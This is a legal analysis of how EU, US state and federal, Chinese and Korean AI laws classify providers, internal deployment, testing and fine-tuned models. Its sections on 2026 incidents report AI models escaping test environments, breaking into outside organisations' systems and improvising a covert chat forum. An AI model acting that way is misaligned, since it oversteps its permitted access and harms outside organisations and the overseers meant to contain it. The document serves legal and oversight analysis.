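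CERRE's retailer becomes a provider under EU law when it adapts the recruitment system to choose employees for promotion, but it wouldn't be a developer in Colorado, where the law exempts businesses that develop technology only for internal use. The vendor isn't responsible as a developer either, since an unaffiliated company changed the system's use, so the altered system has no developer. This does less harm than it might, because a developer's main duty is to inform deployers, and here the retailer would be informing itself. The retailer still owes its employees a deployer's notices and explanations, but nobody has to assess the altered system before the retailer uses it.

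The hospital would have even fewer duties. Colorado exempts health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law from most of the statute, except when they make employment decisions. For the triage tool, the hospital would mainly have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

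## Placing on the market: models in testing and internal use

Before the recruitment firm releases a new version of its software, it tests it on old CVs. The AI Act does not cover these tests because the firm has not yet supplied the new version to anyone. Large AI developers rely on the same rule when they test new models. The rule became controversial in 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached other organisations' computer systems during tests.

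### Why the duties depend on supply

Like EU product-safety law, the AI Act makes a maker's duties depend on supplying a product. A prototype in a workshop can usually hurt only the people who work there, and workplace law already protects them. The date of first supply is fairly easy to establish, and from then on authorities can order the maker to withdraw the product. If the duties began earlier, companies would have to do paperwork for every design they tried and abandoned.

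This reasoning assumes that a product stays with its maker until release, but a model with network access may affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

The Act's duties begin with either *placing on the market* or *putting into service*. The *Article 2* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a system or model in the EU. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

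The Act applies to an AI system when it is placed on the market or put into service, but to a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model only when it is placed on the market, because the Act has no concept of putting a model into service. It is therefore unclear whether a company that develops a GPAI model and keeps it for itself takes on a model provider's duties.

### The exclusions for research and testing

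Three provisions protect research and development:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.
- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 3(63), the definition of a GPAI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

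The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. The Act does not apply when the recruitment firm tests its agent on old CVs, but it probably does when the firm sends trial invitations to real applicants. Calling a laboratory test a real-world test because the model got out would stretch the term, which describes planned trials.

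Article 2(6) matters most to companies that use AI to do AI research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) interprets it narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the provider supplies the result or puts it to use. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it counts scaling up production as product-oriented.

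For AI, this suggests looking at the scale and purpose of the research. A small model that researchers train to deceive people, in order to study deception under controlled conditions, would count as scientific on both grounds. A system that finds ways to use a company's chips more efficiently would not, because its purpose is to improve products.

Pistillo acknowledges problems with both tests. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific. The preamble to the GDPR counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is hard to judge because a discovery about how models work may be used in the next product. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues more generally that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

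### Provisions that reach back before release

Other parts of the Act seem to apply before a provider supplies a model. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. The EU's code of practice for GPAI models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, expressly covers development before release. Its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act.

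The duty to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can also arise before training is complete, which would be impossible if the exclusions removed every duty before release. But notifying the Commission is a much lighter duty than preventing harm, so this doesn't prove that the safety duties begin as early.

The third difficulty is internal use. Recital 97 exempts a developer that uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the examples in the European Commission's guidelines, using a model for internal processes counts as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to such a product or service, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU.

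This rule stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", since nobody outside the company receives the model, but it closes a gap. Without it, a company could use a powerful GPAI model to make decisions about thousands of people and have no duties as a model provider, because it never offered the model to anyone else.

### Internal deployment

*Internal deployment* means making a model or system available for use only within the developer's own organisation. Some models stay internal permanently, while others are later released. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

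The argument that the Act covers internal AI systems is fairly simple. If an American developer gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent that nobody else can use, it supplies a system for its own use in the EU, which fits the definition of "putting into service". But the Act imposes few duties for a coding agent because it is not a high-risk system, and the duties that address dangerous capabilities apply to the model inside it.

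Pistillo considers two ways to bring that model under the Act. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the developer's own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity this way, but reading the Act the same way would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work inside a company, so most internally deployed models would be covered.

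This argument depends on a recital, which cannot override an article, and Article 3(9) requires a supply on the EU market. Location also matters. If only staff in California use the agent, nobody has put it into service in the EU. The Act could still cover the agent if colleagues in Dublin used its output, since Article 2(1)(c) applies to systems whose output people use in the EU. But that provision does not mention models.

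The table applies the Commission's guidelines and Pistillo's reading to a developer's own uses of a GPAI model in the EU. The first four rows assume that the model is part of a working system.

| Internal use | Has the developer placed the model on the market? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying up internal documents | Probably not | It is not essential to a service and affects nobody's rights |
| Screening the developer's own job applicants | Yes | It affects people's rights |
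| Checking a paid chatbot's answers before customers see them | Probably | The service may depend on it |
| Writing code to train the next model | Disputed | It may be essential to a future product, but not to a current one |
| Testing in a closed environment before any other use | No | Article 2(8) excludes it |
| Studying deception in a model built only for that | No | Article 2(6) excludes it |

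Using models to train their successors is probably the most important of these cases. Google DeepMind, for example, used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to make Google's data centres more efficient and to improve the training of the language models that the agent runs on. The data centres serve customers, so that use has a good claim to be essential. Improved training benefits customers only when Google releases the resulting model. The code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so it would be odd if this use in particular fell outside the Act.

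### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models were involved, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of GPAI providers.

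More cases became public in September. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. On 18 September Google announced that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an outside laboratory had run the test and that Google had waited nearly two months to tell the public.

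Soares reported that the European Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 21 September. The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report of 14 October cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers objected that the research exemption put testing outside the Act's scope.

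On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had breached any EU-based organisations.

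### The argument that the Act does not apply

The argument against applying the Act to these tests has four premises:

1. Only a provider has a GPAI provider's duties, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.
2. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity.
3. The company was testing the model and had not supplied it to anyone.
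4. Article 2(8) excludes testing before supply, and the GPAI definition excludes models in development before supply.

If all four premises are true, the company had no duties under the Act for that model, whatever the model did to outsiders. The first two come almost directly from the Act's definitions. The Act's wording also supports the fourth, since neither exclusion makes an exception for tests that go wrong.

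The third premise depends on whether each model was already on the market when OpenAI ran its test. If EU customers could already use Sol, the exclusion did not cover it, because Article 2(8) covers testing only before a model reaches the market. The argument could then apply only to the other model. Even an unreleased model could count as placed on the market under the Commission's guidelines if the company had given it to its own staff for everyday work.

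Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that opinion was divided on how the AI Office may use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. Gori called the Act "product legislation" and mentioned the EU's rules on liability for defective products, which let manufacturers argue that a product left their control without their consent. That defence makes sense for stolen goods. Gori asked whether it is enough that an AI model's developer did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent one.

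### The argument that the Act applies

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The company already supplies GPAI models with systemic risk in the EU, so it is a provider.
2. Such a provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle.
3. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, so it includes tests before release.
4. The model in the test belongs to the lifecycle of a model that the company has placed on the market.

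On these premises, a company that fails to contain a model during a test may have breached its duty to reduce systemic risk. The Commission agrees with the second and third premises. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of pre-training until the model is retired.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The Act imposes duties for particular models, and selling one model does not make a company the provider of every model it develops. If the tested model is new, the company's existing products do not bring that model under the Act.

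The Commission could instead argue that the duties begin on release but cover what the provider did earlier. Suppose a model escapes from a test in July and the company releases it in October. The AI Office could then ask whether the company had assessed the risk properly during development. This reading fits the exclusions and gives the lifecycle rule some effect, but it provides no remedy until October, and none if the company never releases the model.

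That would create a poor incentive, because a developer would face the least scrutiny over a model that it considered too dangerous to sell but continued to use itself. Pistillo describes a similar anomaly, in which excluding internal GPAI models would mean the Act covered internal systems built on simpler models but not those built on the most capable ones.

### A new model or a stage of an existing one

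Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run count as the same model. An experimental version can therefore belong to a model already on the market, even if no customer has ever used that version.

| Model in the test | New model? | Does the Act apply to the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The version that customers already use | No | Yes |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a released one | No | Yes, under the Commission's lifecycle rule |
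| A model from a new pre-training run that the company later releases | Yes | Disputed, but the company has duties at least from release |
| A model from a new pre-training run that the company only uses internally | Yes | Only if the internal use counts as placing on the market |
| A model from a new pre-training run that the company abandons | Yes | Probably not |

An experimental version is more likely to come under the Act if the developer built it on an existing product than if the developer trained it from scratch. This distinction has little to do with how dangerous the version is, since a model from a new and larger pre-training run may well be more capable. The rule is better suited to documenting models than to containing tests.

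The answer also depends on whether two models share a pre-training run. Only the developer has this information, and it cannot be inferred from product names, so the AI Office would have to ask for training records. A company that believed its model was outside the Act might refuse to provide them. The office could still demand records about the company's released models, which should show whether the tested model came from the same run.

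A developer can also argue that Article 2(8) protects testing of an unreleased version even if an earlier version is on sale. This argument conflicts with the Commission's broad view of what a model is, because the article refers to "AI models", not versions. But that view comes from non-binding guidelines, and a court might accept it for paperwork but hesitate to narrow an exclusion that legislators wrote into the Act on that basis.

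### What companies must report

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Whether a company must report an escape from a test therefore depends on whether the Act covers the model and whether the incident was serious enough.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting its duty to report narrowly, since the Hugging Face break-in seemed to be the most serious of its known incidents. OpenAI may have reported that incident as a precaution, so the report does not establish that it accepts a duty to report on models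 in testing.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident was a "serious incident" under the Act. Fischer and Presta point out that the Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and that the incident arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has interpreted the term to include cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be.

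If the Act covers only released models, the AI Office may learn least about incidents that happen before release. Suppose a new model escapes from a test in March, its developer fixes the fault, and the model goes on sale in September. The developer might have no duty to report the escape in March, and the office could lose six months in which it might have warned other laboratories about the same weakness.

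### What the AI Office could order

Even if the Act applies, some of the AI Office's powers suit released products better than tests. The office can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its availability in the EU, but none of these measures affects a model that has never been available. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warned that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and is using another.

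Pandit suggested restricting models' internet access until their developers have solved the safety problems. This would address the danger directly but would regulate how a company runs its laboratory, which product law normally leaves to the company. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He mentioned access to models, independent evaluations and required safeguards, along with restrictions on models "placed on the EU market".

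### How California covers internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most advanced models, avoids much of this dispute because it explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. This duty applies even if a developer never supplies the model to anyone. Pistillo contrasts this with the AI Act, which does not clearly state whether it covers internal models.

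A developer could still argue that the wording distinguishes testing a model from using it, although a company that runs a model on its own computers to learn what it can do is using it in the ordinary sense. SB 53 also limits this duty to catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that caused modest damage.

SB 53 sets firmer deadlines for incident reports than the AI Act does. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta found that no escape so far had clearly met the definition. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, under essentially the same definition.

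## Frontier model and service provider: categories in American and Asian law

The recruitment firm has duties under the AI Act but none under California's and New York's advanced AI laws, which cover only developers of very large models. China and South Korea could both regulate the firm, mainly because of the service it offers rather than the model it uses.

### California's definitions

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines its categories in steps:

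1. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
3. A *frontier developer* has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
4. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

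The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to produce its first release. The total is 9 × 10^25, so this release is not a frontier model. If the laboratory trains the released version with another 2 × 10^25, the second release reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. If it instead goes back to the base model and uses the same amount, the second release totals 9 × 10^25 and is not a frontier model, though it might be equally capable.

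Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. A California State Assembly analysis calls the report for developers below $500 million "less stringent".

The revenue test covers all revenue, not just revenue from AI. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing avoids the heavier duties, however large its model, unless it belongs to a company with enough revenue, such as a supermarket chain. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review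 the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators have amended it and removed the distillation clause, and it now defines these terms almost exactly as California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two revenue tests as identical.

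New York adds administrative requirements for large frontier developers. Under the state legislature's text, they must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so it sets no penalty for smaller ones that fail to report.

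Both states define an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs from its input. The EU uses nearly the same words to define an AI *system*. The American definition could therefore include the filters, prompts and tools around the trained parameters. This rarely affects whether a law applies, because the threshold counts only training. But it could affect whether a developer that gives a frontier model a web browser, for example, has "substantially modified" it and must publish a new report. New York lets large developers set their own test for substantial modification and explain it in their frameworks.

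### How the American categories differ from the EU's

The closest EU category is the general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Question | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threshold? | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Can a developer rebut the result? | Yes | No |
| Can officials designate a model below it? | Yes | No |
| Does generating private training data count? | Yes | The definition does not mention it |
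| Does revenue matter? | Not for entering the category | Yes, for the heavier duties |
| When does a downstream modifier qualify? | Above one third of the original compute, as a first test | When its own training exceeds 10^26 |

The American laws have no equivalent of the EU's lower tier, so the developer of a foundation model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duty under them to document training data or adopt a copyright policy.

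The American count includes integer operations, while the AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. At least on a literal reading of the Act, a developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic could reduce its EU total but not its American one.

### What happens when a capable model is below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan was mainly discussing how to measure AI progress, but the disclosure also bears on both state laws. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes training after the pre-training run, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving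 out reinforcement learning.

Anthropic is presumably still a frontier developer, since "most" suggests that at least one model exceeded the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did. The company's revenue is also far above $500 million. But most of the duties that come with this status apply only to its frontier models. The table applies New York's text, plus one California rule, to a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

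| Duty | Does it apply to the smaller model? |
|---|---|
| Filing a disclosure statement and paying fees | The company must do this anyway because of its larger models |
| Publishing and following a risk framework | Only if the company's framework includes smaller models |
| Publishing a report at release | No |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | No |
| Sending summaries of risks from internal use | No |
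| Not misleading people about catastrophic risk | No, the rule covers only statements about frontier models |
| Not misleading people about compliance with the framework | Yes, if the statement is about the framework |
| Protecting whistleblowers (California) | Yes |

Under the rule in the second row, a company has some control over its own duties. New York penalises a large developer that does not comply with its own framework. If Anthropic promises in its framework to test every Claude model, skipping the tests on a smaller one could be a violation. The company could avoid this by limiting the framework to frontier models, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

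California's whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier developer's foundation models, not only its frontier models. They protect employees who work on safety risks, so an engineer in that role could report a serious danger from the smaller Claude model even though Anthropic had no duty to publish a report on it.

All of this applies only if the company has trained at least one model above the threshold. A competitor that trained every model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under either law, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities.

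Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that a test based only on 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic had been proposing since June to lower the threshold to 10^25. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate only competitors. The change would also make the American threshold match the EU's.

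McCandlish also argued that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the threshold. A lower threshold alone would probably not have brought it under regulation, because the states define critical safety incidents narrowly. New York's definition requires death, bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk.

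### The "covered model derivative" in SB 1047

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with fine-tuning more directly. Its main category, the *covered model*, was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

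The bill also defined a *covered model derivative*, which included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold. It required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from creating an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. If the recruitment firm had fine-tuned a covered model on its CVs, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have had to consider that kind of modification in its safeguards.

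SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 30% of 10^26 operations, close to the one third that the European Commission later chose. But SB 1047's threshold was a fixed amount, while the Commission's is a share of the original model's training compute. If the original model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 6% of that compute would have created a new covered model under SB 1047. Under the Commission's criterion, the modifier would need to use about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to reach the threshold.

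This approach made a company responsible for every derivative, but it burdened developers of open models, who cannot monitor or recall copies that other people download. The threshold relieved them of responsibility for modifications that cost tens of millions of dollars, but they were still responsible for the small modifications that can remove a model's safeguards. The bill put that duty on the developer best able to test the original model, not on whoever removed the safeguards.

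The definition of a covered model changed as the bill developed, and the Institute for Law & AI discusses two versions in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. An early version also covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It would probably have included many of the Claude models that are now below the threshold, but companies would have needed to predict a model's performance before training it. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure.

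### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model now

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no category for derivatives. Suppose a laboratory trains an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the recruitment firm fine-tunes it with 10^21. The result is probably still a frontier model, because its training used more than 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The firm used a tiny fraction of that, so it has no duties under either law.

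The original laboratory has to publish a report only on models that it deploys itself, which do not include the firm's version. However, New York's law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If the laboratory is a large frontier developer, its framework should therefore cover catastrophic risks that it can foresee from other people's fine-tuning. It must assess those risks when it publishes the parameters, but nobody has to assess the version that the firm later creates.

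If that version caused a catastrophe, the laboratory might have to report the incident, since New York's rule covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models. The laboratory could still argue that another person may be responsible for the harm, because the statute expressly preserves that right for large developers.

If companies split the training, they can produce a frontier model without any of them being a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough to qualify as a frontier developer. New York's definition of a "person" partly addresses this by including a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the split together could count as one developer, though two that had no contact would not.

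### Definitions in the federal bills

Three proposals for regulating advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of a foundation model from the state laws and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It divides developers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

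| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and undergo annual audits, and independent organisations would also assess the very large ones. Because the bill adds a spending test, it can use a much lower revenue threshold than California does. But a company must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would not count as a large developer.

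One weakness of the July text is that it let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill tells the regulator to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Even if Anthropic's figures had persuaded the regulator, it could not have adopted the company's proposed threshold of 10^25.

The other weakness is the definition of "substantial modification". The bill defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the parameters or adding a feature, that requires a new risk assessment. That is a sensible reason to require a new report, and it covers agents better than a compute test does. But the bill also uses the term in its list of training that counts towards the 10^26 threshold. The definition makes little sense there, because releasing a model's parameters takes no training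 compute.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. It would therefore cover a model that its developer never intended to sell, which MONITOR's approval requirement might not.

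The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Limiting growth in capabilities requires a reliable way to compare successive models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A laboratory could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

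### China: the service and the export

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, regulate services. A *provider* is an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content, including through an API. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such services. They set no compute threshold, so a company that runs a popular chatbot on a small model can have more duties than a laboratory that keeps a much larger model for internal use.

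Under Chinese law, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and offers the result to the public is a provider because it offers the service, regardless of how much fine-tuning it did. It is responsible for the content as a producer of online information. The Shanghai court took this approach to AlienChat, whose developers had not changed any parameters.

The model still affects which administrative procedure applies. A service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. An app that calls an already filed model can usually go through a simpler local registration.

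The October 2026 draft export list from China's Commerce Ministry uses different categories, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft restricts deploying a listed model overseas but not offering access to it through websites, apps or APIs. It also exempts technology that developers have already open-sourced or published in papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

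Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a listed model and a customer in Germany. The laboratory needs a licence to install the model on a server in Frankfurt, but the list doesn't cover requests that the customer sends to a server in Hangzhou. This distinction protects the model's parameters, which a foreign company could copy or modify once it had them. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the laboratory has placed the model on the market in both cases, because the Act covers what people in the EU can use.

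The exemption for public technology raises the problem of fine-tuning again. If a laboratory publishes a base model and later fine-tunes it privately, most of the information in the new model is already public, but the new parameters are not. The laboratory could send the German customer a low-rank adapter, which is a small file, and let the customer download the base model. A rule about exporting models would need to specify whether sending the adapter counts. If sending it does not count, a company could export much of the value of a private model that way.

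### South Korea: operators, users and affected people

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates two kinds of *AI business operator*. A development operator develops AI and provides it to others. A utilisation operator uses AI from a development operator to offer products or services. The Act also distinguishes *users*, who receive those products or services, from *affected persons*, whose lives, safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects.

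The second kind of operator differs from an EU deployer. An employer that buys screening software to choose its own staff is a deployer in the EU but generally a user in Korea, because it does not offer an AI product to anyone. Under the Korean Act, most duties fall on the company that sold the software, and the job applicants are affected persons.

The Korean Act lists recruitment as an example of "high-impact" AI, for which it requires measures such as risk management, user protection and human oversight. If a utilisation operator receives a system whose developer has already taken these measures, and the operator does not significantly change the system's functions, the enforcement decree treats the operator as having taken them too. This resembles the EU's rule on substantial modification, but the Korean test is about functions, so retraining a system without giving it a new function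 might not count as a significant change.

Korea also has safety duties for the most computationally demanding AI. The enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Unlike the American laws and the EU's, the Act applies the threshold to an AI *system* and does not define a model separately. If two companies build different products on the same very large model, both products could meet the threshold under the Act's wording because they rely on the same training. Read literally, the Act would then require a company to manage risks from training it did not carry out.

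### One product in four jurisdictions

Suppose the recruitment firm builds its product on an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations by a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue. The firm fine-tunes the model on a million CVs and sells an online service that ranks applicants and answers their questions in a chat window. The table shows how the four jurisdictions would probably classify it once the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

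| Jurisdiction | Original model | Product | Recruitment firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk | High-risk AI system | Provider of the system | Deployer |
| California, under SB 53 | Foundation model, but not a frontier model | No category | No role | No role |
| China | Technology used to offer the service | Generative AI service, if the chat is open to the public | Service provider | User |
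| South Korea | No separate category | High-impact and generative AI | AI business operator | User |

California's other laws still apply, including those on discrimination in employment. But under SB 53, even the original developer has no duties for this model. If training the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer would be a large frontier developer, but the firm and the employers would still have no role under SB 53.

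In China, the chat window could determine whether the firm offers a service to the public. If only the employers' own recruiters used the product, the firm could argue that it did not. In South Korea, it is unclear whether fine-tuning somebody else's model makes the firm a development operator, a utilisation operator or both.

Applicants would also receive different information. EU employers must tell applicants about the system. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the firm to notify its users, but the employer is the user of the ranking function. An applicant in Seoul who never opens the chat window might therefore not be notified under that Act, although Korean data protection law gives people a right to ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

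## Search engine, product or speech: chatbots under older laws

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online intermediaries, in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American rules on defective products are decades older. Neither mentions chatbots, so regulators and judges have had to choose among categories meant for other things. They have argued most about whether ChatGPT is a search engine and whether a companion chatbot is a product.

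### What the DSA means by a search engine

The DSA regulates three kinds of "intermediary services". Mere conduits transmit information, caching services keep temporary copies, and hosting services store information at a user's request. An *online platform*, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public.

An *online search engine* is an intermediary service that takes queries on any subject, searches "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission can designate a search engine or platform as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, such as those to elections and minors, and undergo annual independent audits.

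OpenAI publishes figures for ChatGPT's search feature, but not for ChatGPT as a whole. Search Engine Land reported the first two figures below, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Period before March 2025 report | 11.2 million | 25% |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
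| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

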